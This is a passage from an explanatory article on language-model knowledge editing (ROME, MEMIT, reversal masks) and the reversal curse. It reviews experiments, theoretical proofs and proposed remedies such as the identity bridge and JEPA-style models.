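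To test this, they looked for weights that all edits depend on. They made thousands of separate ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, each of which produced its own edited matrix Ŵ. They then trained a single mask K, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the matrix, and multiplied it with each edited matrix entry by entry:

W_masked = Ŵ ⊙ K

A one in the mask keeps a weight and a zero removes it. The mask was trained to make the model prefer the original answer again, while removing no more than about 10% of the weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to normal. If every edit depended on different weights, a mask trained on some edits shouldn't reverse others.

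They trained the mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 new ones. Before masking, GPT-2 XL preferred the original answer in 0.2% of cases. With the mask, it did so for 82% of the unseen edits, and for 77% its top prediction matched the unedited model's. The mask also reversed 77% of edits to relations absent from its training. Masks for two newer models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, reversed 79% and 68% of unseen ROME edits, and masks for MEMIT reversed between 70% and 78%.

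Holmov and colleagues also separated the contributions of MLP and attention layers to the answer's score. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the MLP contributed 4.55 to the new answer, compared with 0.13 to the original answer in the unedited model. Attention's contribution then rose sharply in later layers, while that of later MLP layers stayed roughly similar. The mask removed most of the extra contribution from attention. In Llama 3.2, the signal at the edited layer was only modestly stronger than normal, and the sharp rise in attention's contribution came much later.

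In another experiment, the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME calculated and inserted its edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need these weights, but 38% of edits still succeeded without them. Removing any tenth of a layer's weights might also make editing harder, so a random mask of the same size would be a useful control.

The reversals are good evidence that the model as a whole still holds the old fact after an edit. They are weaker evidence that the fact survives in the edited matrix. In the small matrix that credited Daphne Barrington with Uriah Hawthorne's composition, the edit cancelled her link to the film completely:

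```
    | 0  0  0  0 |
Ŵ = | 0  0  0  0 |
    | 0  0  0  0 |
    | 1  0  1  0 |
```

The second row, which used to produce the film, now contains only zeros, and a mask can't turn a 0 back into a 1. But it can delete the 1 in the first column, so the matrix returns nothing for Barrington. If other layers also link her to the film, they then determine the answer, and the model outputs the film again.

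A real matrix spreads its facts over many weights, so a mask might uncover traces of the old fact there too. Either way, an edit that overwrites a fact in one layer can still leave it intact elsewhere in the model. Suppression is therefore largely compatible with overriding, since in both explanations the new signal outweighs information that remains elsewhere. Holmov and colleagues add that it does so through attention. Their evidence for the role of attention is less direct, because the mask removes the strong signal and the extra attention together, so the signal might outweigh the old answer partly through other mechanisms.

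### When a successful edit is evidence

Whether a successful edit supports a claim about storage depends on how often the edit would have succeeded if the claim were false. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a layer stores a fact. If edits succeed 99% of the time at layers that store the fact and 96% of the time at layers that don't, a success should raise our estimate only slightly:

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.96) ≈ 0.51

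If edits at the wrong layers succeeded only 30% of the time, the same success would raise it to 0.77. The figures are invented, but the first case resembles ROME in GPT-J, where success at one layer is weak evidence because ROME would probably have succeeded at most other layers.

A fair test therefore needs the best possible edits at other locations. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) show how a weaker comparison can mislead. They studied truthfulness, a general tendency rather than a single fact, in a model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they selected the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple fixed vector to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads worked much less well, which looked like strong evidence that the selected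 heads had a special role.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits to the selected heads now worked about as well as training across all the heads, but so did many of the edits to random heads. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked just as well. None of those five heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The selected heads' earlier advantage had come largely from the simple edit, which used the same measurements as the selection.

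The same problem could affect the evidence for knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues had much more success editing the neurons they had identified than random ones, but they used one simple kind of edit for both. A trained edit might have changed facts through the random neurons too. But truthfulness may be easier to influence from many places than a particular fact is, so the result for attention heads doesn't show that the same is true of neurons.

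Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits alone can't provide evidence of where a fact is located. A successful edit would be stronger evidence if the best available edits failed everywhere else, or if the layers where edits worked changed from fact to fact along with the tracing results. ROME in GPT-J met neither condition. Even if an edit met either one, the edited layer might only carry the fact or convert it into a readable form. Ruling that out would require evidence that the fact comes from that layer's own weights.

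A successful ROME edit is better evidence of how a model can store a fact than of how it stored the original one. The edit shows that attaching one new association to the subject's last token in one MLP layer can be enough to change the answer across several wordings. Training may have stored the original fact in the same form, in another layer, or in several layers at once.

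## The reversal curse: what the experiments found

ROME's edits work in only one direction, but this could be specific to ROME, which inserts a single key with a single value. Berglund and colleagues tested whether ordinary training has the same limit by fine-tuning models on invented facts, which means training existing models further on a small collection of new texts. Because the researchers prepared the texts themselves, they knew the order in which each fact was stated. They also ran an experiment on real celebrities and another on instructions.

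### Invented people

GPT-4 made up names and descriptions for the experiment, and the researchers paired them at random. Each description fitted only one person, so the reverse question also had a single right answer. The facts came in three groups of 30:

- name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"
- description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"
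- both orders, in separate texts

The facts in both orders served only as training material, to give the models a chance to learn that a fact stated in one order also holds in the other. Every fact appeared in 30 wordings for each order, for a total of 3,600 texts.

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on these texts and tested them with new wordings. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave exactly the right answer this often:

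| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name. The table also shows that GPT-3 could name people from their descriptions. It did so almost perfectly for people whose descriptions had come first in training, and failed only for those whose names had come first.

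A model might fail to produce the right name but still assign it a higher probability than a wrong one. The researchers tested this for the name-first facts by giving the model the description and comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random wrong name. They trained each of the four model sizes three times, and none of the 12 runs showed a significant difference. In 11 of them, the right name was slightly less probable on average.

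Models may favour some names whatever the prompt, which could hide a weak association between a description and its name in this comparison. A smaller experiment with a Llama model avoided the problem by scoring the same name, Daphne Barrington, after her own description and after other people's. The name scored no higher after her own. This experiment trained only a set of vectors placed before the prompt, not the model's weights, so it wasn't quite the same kind of learning.

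The researchers also tried varying the training settings, fine-tuning a Llama model in the ordinary way, and enlarging the collection to 40,000 texts, but none of these changes helped. After training on the larger collection, the smallest GPT-3 model correctly answered 99.9% of the questions that asked for a name when the training texts had put the description first, but none when they had put the name first.

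Berglund and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict what people write, not what is true, so a model could have inferred that B is A without ever writing it. But people who state a fact in one order often state it in the other too, sometimes in the same document. A model that had learned this pattern in earlier training would assign "B is A" a higher probability after learning "A is B". The comparison of probabilities showed no such increase.

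### Celebrities and their parents

For the experiment that includes Tom Cruise and his mother, Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It could answer 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, repeating the question ten times because some parents have several children. GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once for only 33% of the pairs.

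The two percentages have different denominators. The 79% is a share of all the parents the researchers asked about, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent.

GPT-4 may also have refused some questions because OpenAI had trained it to protect private individuals. Such refusals can't fully explain the gap, because the researchers found a similar one in Llama models without that training.

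A more serious limitation is that GPT-4's training data is unknown, so the experiment can't separate two explanations for the gap. Articles about celebrities probably mention the celebrity before the parent, so the gap could arise because GPT-4 can't reverse what it learns. It could also arise because the parents' names are rare, and a model may be worse at recalling facts from a rare name than from a famous one.

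The experiments with invented people and with instructions are controlled tests because the researchers chose the order of every fact and could compare the two orders directly. The celebrity experiment only suggests how the problem might appear in practice. Its scores come from a 2023 model, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### Instructions

In the experiment on instructions, Berglund and colleagues used 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". They fine-tuned some Llama models on instructions that put the question first ("Answer [question] with [answer]") and others on instructions that put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]").

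For 1,000 of the pairs, the training texts also showed the question followed by its answer, so the models could learn what the instructions meant. The researchers then asked the models the remaining 100 questions. Models trained with the question first answered correctly more than 80% of the time, while those trained with the answer first did so less than 7% of the time.

Both groups of models were given the same kind of test, so the difference must come from the order in the training texts. Even the few successes after answer-first training were probably luck, since a model that answers a question about books with a book title from its training texts will occasionally be right.

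### Evidence from other methods

Fine-tuning on a few thousand short texts is very different from pretraining, a model's original training on an enormous amount of text. But Berglund and colleagues describe two other studies from 2023 that suggest the reversal curse affects pretraining too.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much adding a particular text to the training data would change a model's output. For completions such as "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was", texts that mention the office before the name had far more influence than texts with the name first. The name-first texts seemed to help only by making the words of the answer more probable in general. In translation from English to Mandarin, texts with the Mandarin first also had much less influence.

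This evidence comes from pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights, so it doesn't depend on fine-tuning or invented facts. But influence functions rely on several approximations, and the results are hard for others to check because the models were private.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models from scratch on invented data. They included varied versions of the texts, as Berglund and colleagues had done, but the models still failed completely when asked for the facts in reverse.

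Newer controlled experiments also found the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), which proposes a remedy, describes training on 100 randomly matched pairs of real-life names, presented as husband and wife or as parent and child. When the training data stated the relation in only one direction, accuracy in the other direction stayed at zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tests whether models fail because they haven't learned how a relation and its inverse are connected. It rules this out and attributes the failure to the order of the training text.

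### Facts in the prompt

Models can reverse a fact that is in their prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a statement about an invented person, along with three worked examples, and asked for the same fact in the other order. The three larger models were right every time. The smallest, with 350 million weights, scored 100% on name-first statements and 96.7% on description-first ones.

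The comparison with fine-tuning is somewhat unfair, because the prompt contained the one relevant statement, while the fine-tuned models had learned facts about many people. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues made the comparison fairer in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the entire collection of texts about invented people in its prompt, and separately fine-tuned the same model on those texts. They tested the model by giving it a description and comparing the probabilities it assigned to four names, one of them correct.

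With the texts in its prompt, Gemini was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description. The low score partly reflects this bias, so it can't show by itself that training created no backward link. The experiment that scored the same name after different descriptions is better evidence on that point, because a bias toward certain names can't affect it.

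The advantage of having facts in the prompt was smaller with nonsense words. In this test, Gemini learned 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar words make it harder for the model to reason over a long prompt.

They also found a case where fine-tuning alone had some success in reverse. They built a hierarchy of 110 categories based on real animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense ones, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. After fine-tuning on these articles, Gemini did better than chance on reversed facts, but clearly worse than when it had the articles in its prompt.

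One possible reason is that other facts in the articles gave the model another route to the answer. Suppose the training texts contain "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings". A model that associates wings with birds can get from eagles to birds without reversing the first statement. Real training data is full of connected facts like these, so a model may answer a reverse question correctly even if it can't reverse the original fact. This is another reason results on real people and places are harder to interpret than results on isolated, invented facts.

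### Multiple-choice questions

The models with the facts in their prompts could use the whole statement. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the prompt lists possible answers but doesn't state the fact. They fine-tuned six open chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on the name-first and description-first facts from Berglund and colleagues. They then asked about each fact in both directions, once as an open question and once as a multiple-choice question with four options.

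These are the results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs. The scores for open questions measure how much of the right answer's wording the response contained.

| Order in training | Question | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | From name to description | 94.4 | 71.8% |
| Name first | From description to name | 2.7 | 78.3% |
| Description first | From name to description | 4.9 | 28.1% |
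| Description first | From description to name | 86.1 | 31.4% |

On open questions, the model showed the usual reversal curse. On multiple-choice questions, it could answer in both directions about people whose names had come first in training. But it did little better than guessing about people whose descriptions had come first, even on questions it had answered well without options. The other five models showed the same pattern. Their multiple-choice scores ranged from 64.8% to 75.4% on reverse questions about name-first facts and never exceeded 28.8% on description-first facts.

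The options help because they contain names. The model can start from one, such as "Daphne Barrington", and check whether the description matches, as it can with the yes-or-no questions about edited facts.

Lin and colleagues tested whether models work this way by asking four of them to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The fact began with a name in 70.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. Starting from the name would also explain the failures on description-first facts, where the models had never learned to get from the name to the description. When asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", one model wrote that it was Xavier Pendleton and chose him instead of the correct answer, Uriah Hawthorne.

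Names and descriptions also appeared together in the description-first texts, but there the models were close to guessing. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the models choose whichever name appeared with the description in training, though Lin and colleagues accept that co-occurrence may play some part.

They conclude that the reversal curse is more likely a weakness in backward recall than a failure to understand that A and B are the same. Their results show that a model can use a name-first fact to answer a question asked in reverse. A forward lookup from each option is enough to do this, so the results don't show that the model stores anything in reverse. The need for a name to start from probably also explains why the fine-tuned Gemini model did so badly with four names to choose from. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the names without listing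 them in the prompt, so the model had no name to look up.

### Recognising a fact and producing it

Models are often better at recognising a right answer than at producing it, even when direction doesn't matter. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this the generation-verification gap. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. After each round of training, they asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right.

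All the models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. One likely reason is that judging requires only a yes or no, while producing an answer requires getting every part of a name right.

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on a new answer to each question. The models began giving the new answer, but still confirmed the old, incompatible one when asked about it. Whether a model seems to have replaced a fact can therefore depend on whether we ask it to give an answer or to confirm one.

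This general gap may contribute to success on reverse questions with options, but it can't fully explain Lin and colleagues' results, because their models did worse with options than without them on questions in the trained order.

Small changes to the form of a question can also affect recall. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, note that a model trained on "The capital of X is Y" may complete "The capital of X is" but fail after "The capital of X:". They trained one model on facts in five such forms and another on the same facts as plain statements only. Both models then learned new facts as plain statements. The models recalled the new facts about equally well from statements, but their recall differed sharply on the other forms.

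In that experiment, practice with several forms carried over to new facts. Berglund and colleagues gave their models similar practice in reversal by including some facts in both orders, but it didn't carry over. The setups differ, since Jang and colleagues gave the practice before the new facts and Berglund and colleagues mixed the two together. Still, the contrast suggests that models have more trouble with a change in direction than with a change in the form of the question.

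### Newer models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* has the most extensive results on recent commercial models. It covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had each model answer every question about them eight times, without search. The answer to a direct question is whatever the Wikipedia passage mentions second, and the answer to a reverse question is what it mentions first.

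They also tested whether each model had stored a fact by giving it the passage up to the answer and asking it to supply the rest. GPT-5 could do this for about 95% of the facts. But without step-by-step reasoning, it reliably answered all four questions, two direct and two reverse, for only about 62% of the facts.

GPT-5's scores of 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones cover only the facts it had stored. Choosing facts this way could favour direct questions, because they have the same answers as the questions used to test storage. When the researchers repeated the analysis with all the facts, reverse questions were still substantially harder. Of the 13 models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't do worse on reverse questions.

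Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and by 19 on reverse ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Reasoning narrowed the gap in nine of the 13 models, but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash or the smaller, open Gemma 3 models.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning lets models recall simple facts they otherwise can't, though they warn that a model that invents false facts while reasoning is more likely to give a false final answer. Reasoning might help with reverse questions by letting a model list possible names and then recall forward from each. The scores alone can't confirm this conjecture.

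Davidson and colleagues, however, found that more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models gave correct stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. With little reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score of a basketball game from around 2013 only 50% of the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. The kind of fact may explain the different result, since little that a model could write down would help it recall an arbitrary number. These questions also didn't test reversal.

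*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that the gap disappeared with multiple-choice questions, and that nine models did better in reverse. It infers that models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. The results don't establish this, because a model could also answer by looking up each option in the forward direction, as in the experiments of Lin and colleagues.

The questions are also not a controlled test of the reversal curse. The order of a fact in one Wikipedia passage is weak evidence of its order in the rest of a model's training data, and many of these facts probably appear in both orders somewhere. Some reverse questions also include extra clues to make the answer unique. For example, one asks which film premiered at a particular festival and names the director. The 9-point gap measures how GPT-5 handles reverse questions about Wikipedia facts, not how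 well it would reverse a fact it had seen in only one order.

These scores also don't cover models released since, or models that can search the web. Search would help a user get the right answer, but it would put the fact into the prompt, where even GPT-3 could reverse it. A right answer found this way wouldn't show that the model could recall the fact from its weights.

The original question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is no longer a useful test. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, says newer models will probably answer it correctly and hints that this is related to the original study's date. Since 2023, many people have written about the example, often putting her name before her son's. A model trained on those discussions could have learned the answer in that order.

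## Why recall runs in one direction

The small matrix W = baᵀ + dcᵀ has a reversal curse of its own, even before any edit. It returns Daphne Barrington's film, b, for her vector, a, but nothing for b:

Wb = b(aᵀb) + d(cᵀb) = b × 0 + d × 0 = 0

The matrix does contain the link between the two, as the 1 in row 2, column 1. We could follow it backwards by swapping the rows and columns, which gives the transpose:

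```
     | 0  1  0  0 |
Wᵀ = | 0  0  0  0 |
     | 0  0  0  1 |
     | 0  0  0  0 |
```

Wᵀb = a(bᵀb) + c(dᵀb) = a × 1 + c × 0 = a

A transformer answering a question multiplies by W and never by Wᵀ. Training does use the transpose, but only to work out how to adjust earlier layers. To get from the film to its director, the model would need a 1 in row 1, column 2 of W itself. The forward link is stored in a different entry, and neither entry determines the other.

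This toy example has no relations, and it uses the same vector for Daphne Barrington as question and as answer, which a real model may not do. In a real MLP layer, keys are patterns of neuron activity, so even the transpose would return a pattern, not a name. Some recall also seems to involve more than separate lookups. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that a transformer solved a task that requires combining a chain of memorised links, and describes this as hard to explain if memory is purely associative. Most importantly, we wrote W by hand, so the example shows that a store can work in one direction only, but not why training would produce one.

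### What training rewards

Training on "A is B" rewards a model for making B more probable after A, but not for making A more probable after B.

We can see the effect by training the small matrix instead of writing it. Suppose W starts with only zeros, so that every input gives all four candidates a probability of ¼. We then train it to answer "her film" when the input is Daphne Barrington. Each training step changes W by

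ΔW = η(b − p)aᵀ

where p is the list of current probabilities and η is the size of the step. With η = 1, the first step gives

```
    | −¼  0  0  0 |
W = |  ¾  0  0  0 |
    | −¼  0  0  0 |
    | −¼  0  0  0 |
```

The film's score rises and the other scores fall, but only in the first column, because the only input was a. The second column, which determines the output when the film is the input, stays at zero however long we train. If someone asks who directed the film, all four candidates remain equally likely.

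Real models use the same weights for many inputs, so a training step that strengthens one link could also strengthen others. This explanation, known as the gradient account, therefore gives a reason to expect one-way recall but does not prove that it must occur.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested the account on models that learn by filling in hidden words. Such models can often answer reverse queries, and the researchers suspected this was because the hidden word is sometimes A. When they never hid A, accuracy on invented celebrities fell from 86.4% to 0% in a BERT model, and from 45.0% to 0% in a Gemma model trained with a related method. It also fell to 0% on two other sets of facts. BERT has access to later words, so that access is evidently not enough, and the model must also practise predicting A. For one set of facts, the BERT-style model had to practise predicting both A and B.

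### A proof for simplified models

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that side effects don't rescue reverse recall in two simplified models. One of them takes a single token x and scores each possible next token y with a matrix Θ:

score(y | x) = xᵀΘy

The reverse question has the score yᵀΘx. This equals the forward score, xᵀΘy, for every pair only if Θ is symmetric, and ordinary training doesn't make Θ symmetric.

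In their setup, the model learns many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. The loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the right answers, then obeys

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

L(t) is the training loss at time t, and L_rev(t) is the loss on the one reverse question left out of training. The exponent ε can be as close to zero as we like if the tokens' vectors are long enough, because long random vectors are nearly perpendicular. If ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a millionth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 87% of its starting value. The result also covers a model that has already learned to reverse other pairs, as long as it does not start with confident predictions about the new ones.

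The other model is a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences, such as an entity, an arrow and another entity. If its weights start at zero, the probability of a trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the unseen reverse answer never exceeds 1/M, the chance of guessing it at random from a vocabulary of M tokens. Each entity has its own row of weights, which changes only when that entity is the input, so an entity that has appeared only as an answer still has a row of zeros.

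This would explain why Berglund and colleagues saw no benefit from including other facts in both orders. But the arrow that stands for the relation has no effect on the model's answer, so the model cannot represent the rule that "parent" and "child" are inverses. Its failure to apply such a rule is weak evidence about models that can represent one.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but the probability of the reverse answers stayed the same or fell. The "weights" from B to A remained near zero. In a model this deep, those weights are just the scores it gives A when the input is B, so they confirm the failure but don't explain it.

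Zhu and colleagues point out that a training rule that rewards both directions at once would also teach the model to write "tall is John" after reading "John is tall".

### The missing block of weights

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* offers another proof, along with a remedy. It considers a one-layer transformer that has learned a forward relation from a group of entities A to a group B, such as wives and their husbands. We can divide the weights that matter into four blocks:

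| | Input from group A | Input from group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Output in group A** | A to itself | B to A (reverse) |
| **Output in group B** | A to B (forward) | B to itself |

Many settings of these weights would give the right forward answers. Among the matrices that score every trained answer at least 1 above its rivals, training by small steps tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. A matrix has a low nuclear norm if a few weak patterns are enough to describe it. The theorem shows that after forward-only training, the reverse block of this solution is zero, so the model gives every woman the same score when asked for Bob's wife.

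The proof makes several assumptions:

- Attention stays fixed and gives the entity and the relation equal weight.
- Every entity has its own vector, perpendicular to all the others.
- The vector for the reverse relation is exactly the negative of the vector for the forward relation.
- The model's internal vectors are long enough, and the minimisation problem has only one best solution.

The assumption about relations makes the task easier for the model by building in the fact that "wife" is the opposite of "husband". The researchers justify it by pointing to word vectors, in which relations often correspond to directions. In this proof, unlike the one for three-token sentences, the model represents the inverse relation perfectly but still fails because it lacks the link from Bob to Alice.

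### The identity bridge

The proposed remedy is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which solution has the smallest nuclear norm.

A single couple is enough to see why, if we ignore the relation words. Let g be the weight from Bob to Alice. Forward-only training requires just the link from Alice to Bob, in the bottom left:

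```
| 0  g |
| 1  0 |
```

The nuclear norm of this matrix is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g is 0. The identity sentences also require a link from each person to themselves:

```
| 1  g |
| 1  1 |
```

Now the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, when g is 0, and 2 when g is 1. Filling in the reverse link makes all four entries equal, so one pattern describes the whole matrix. The full theorem shows, under similar assumptions, that the right reverse answer ranks above every other entity. One-layer transformers trained on ten pairs behaved as the two theorems predict, both with and without the identity sentences.

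The researchers then tried the remedy on their randomly matched couples, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The plain identity sentences didn't work at all. What worked was a rewritten version, in which the training data contained three kinds of question:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?", answered "Bob" and repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?", answered "Alice"
- "The name of Bob is?", answered "Bob"

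Accuracy on the test question, "The wife of Bob is?", rose from zero to about 50%, though the abstract in the conference listing for *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* gives 40%. Results for parents and children were similar. The model never saw a sentence in which Bob's name led to Alice's, so this is evidence that a next-token model can learn a reverse link without reversed text.

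This result is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the plain and rewritten versions are equivalent in the simplified model, so both should have worked. The rewritten questions also give the model practice at something close to the test. "Alice's husband" describes Bob, and the model learns that the wife of the person described this way is Alice. If it also learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" are the same person, it can give the same answer when asked about Bob. That explanation depends on how the model represents Bob, which the theorem treats as given.

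Two further results suggest that real names make recall harder. The model was right nearly 100% of the time when each "name" was a one-token number, about 50% of the time with two-token names and only 10% with three-token names. It also learned to copy the name in the question, because "The wife of Alice's husband is?" contains its own answer, and so it answered that Bob's wife is Bob. The copying appeared within a few training steps, faded, and then slowly increased again, competing with the correct answer.

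### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer a different explanation. In neuroscience and psychology, the binding problem is the question of how a brain combines scattered information into a single object or idea. Wang and Sun suggest that language models fail to bind what they learn about an entity, for two reasons.

One possible reason is that the model may represent the same person inconsistently. It builds a vector for Mary Lee Pfeiffer in its lower layers when it reads her name in a question, and another in its upper layers when it is about to produce her name as an answer. If the two vectors are largely unrelated, what the model learns about her as an answer doesn't help when she is the subject of a question.

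The other is entanglement, which occurs when training on one entity disturbs another. Let x and y be the vectors that an MLP layer produces for two people, and let α and β be the patterns of neuron activity that produce them. If both people appear in the same training step, x changes by

Δx = −η(‖α‖² g_x + (αᵀβ) g_y)

g_x and g_y are the gradients for the two vectors, so x should move in the direction −g_x. The second term is a correction meant for y, but it also affects x in proportion to αᵀβ, the overlap between the two patterns, which tends to be larger for people with similar names. Overlapping keys caused the same problem in the small matrix. With the keys a and c′ = 0.6a + 0.8c, the overlap is 0.6, so Daphne Barrington's vector receives 60% of the correction meant for Uriah Hawthorne's.

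Wang and Sun first removed names to test whether they are the obstacle. They trained ordinary decoder-only transformers, the same general type as GPT-2, on invented facts in which every entity was a single unit with its own vector. The facts used six pairs of inverse relations. The training data included both directions of every fact about one set of entities, but only one direction of each fact about another set.

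The models learned to supply the missing direction. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.975 and generally rose with the number of entities seen in both directions. When the researchers gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0% regardless of model depth.

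Names may be only part of the explanation. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, each entity was also a single token, yet the models failed to recall facts in reverse. Those models had only 140 pairs to learn the rule from, while Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities and trained for up to three million steps. The setups also differ in other ways, and neither paper isolates the difference that matters.

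### An architecture built to test the diagnosis

If inconsistency is the problem, a model that represents an entity the same way as subject and as answer should do better. Wang and Sun built one using a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed. Their model predicts a vector instead of the next token.

One model has a recognition module that turns each name into a vector, and a semantic module that takes the vectors for a subject and a relation and predicts a vector for the answer. Training pushes the predicted vector closer to the recognition module's vector for the right entity than to its vectors for other entities. The model therefore uses the same vector for Mary Lee Pfeiffer whether she is the subject or the answer.

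This brought reverse recall back, though less reliably in deeper models. These are the mean reciprocal ranks, averaged over three runs:

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

Wang and Sun had expected entanglement to build up from layer to layer, and both the table and the effect of shared names fit that expectation. In these runs, ten entities shared each first name and each surname. When twenty shared each name, the scores of deeper models fell almost to zero.

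They also tried to reduce entanglement directly. Widening the layers helped a little. Replacing the recognition module's last MLP layer with a memory layer, which in effect gives each distinct name its own entry, helped much more. Extra capacity can't explain the improvement, since a wide module with ordinary layers had nearly as many effective weights. But an ordinary next-token transformer with a memory layer still failed, so separating the entities helped only when the model also represented them consistently.

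These experiments are good evidence that representation matters, but they don't rule out the gradient account. JEPA changes what training rewards as well as how the model represents entities. When the model learns to predict B's vector from A, training can also adjust the vector it uses when B is the subject, so a forward fact can influence the reverse answer. The test was also easier than ordinary recall, because the model only had to rank known entities, not write a name. Wang and Sun acknowledge that they designed the solution for this task. They had to decide in advance where in the network the concepts are, and their memory layer would cause problems if one person had two names.

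### Scale, data and causal models

The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | A larger model | More facts in both orders | Causal models trained on one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | No help | No help with a fact seen in one order | Fail |
| *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* | No clear prediction | Not needed if identity sentences are present | Can succeed |
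| Wang and Sun | Depth hurts, width helps slightly | Helps if representations are consistent | Can succeed |

Causal models are those that, like GPT-3 and unlike BERT, can't use later tokens.

The evidence on scale doesn't distinguish well between the accounts. Berglund and colleagues found no improvement across four sizes of GPT-3, which fits the gradient account. It also fits the binding account, because larger models are usually deeper and wider, and the effects of depth and width could cancel out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* finds that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall the stored ones better, although it didn't control the order in which the models learned the facts.

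With more training data, a model can learn that two relations are inverses and still recall facts poorly in reverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* trained small transformers on invented families, then tested them on new people described in the prompt. With 2,000 training families, the models almost never inferred that if A is the father of B, then B is the son of A. With 10,000, they did so about 95% of the time. But their recall of facts from the weights still dropped sharply when the question reversed the order. Both the gradient and binding accounts can explain this. Learning the inverse rule doesn't help if nothing leads from B to A, or if the model doesn't connect B as an answer with B as a subject.

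Causal models provide the clearest test because some of them recall facts in an order they never saw. The transformers without names are one example, and the models in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* are another. The paper describes 27 causal transformers trained from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the training data included everyone's sons and daughters but left out who their fathers and mothers were. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly.

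Whether the models could also name the missing parents depended on chance and on weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. With little weight decay, every model failed. With more, some models were almost always right, while others with the same weight decay but a different random start still failed. With the identity bridge, accuracy was also higher with more weight decay, at 12% for a setting of 0.15 and 55% for 0.30. Shrinking the weights makes it harder to memorise each fact separately, which may push a model towards a solution that covers both directions.

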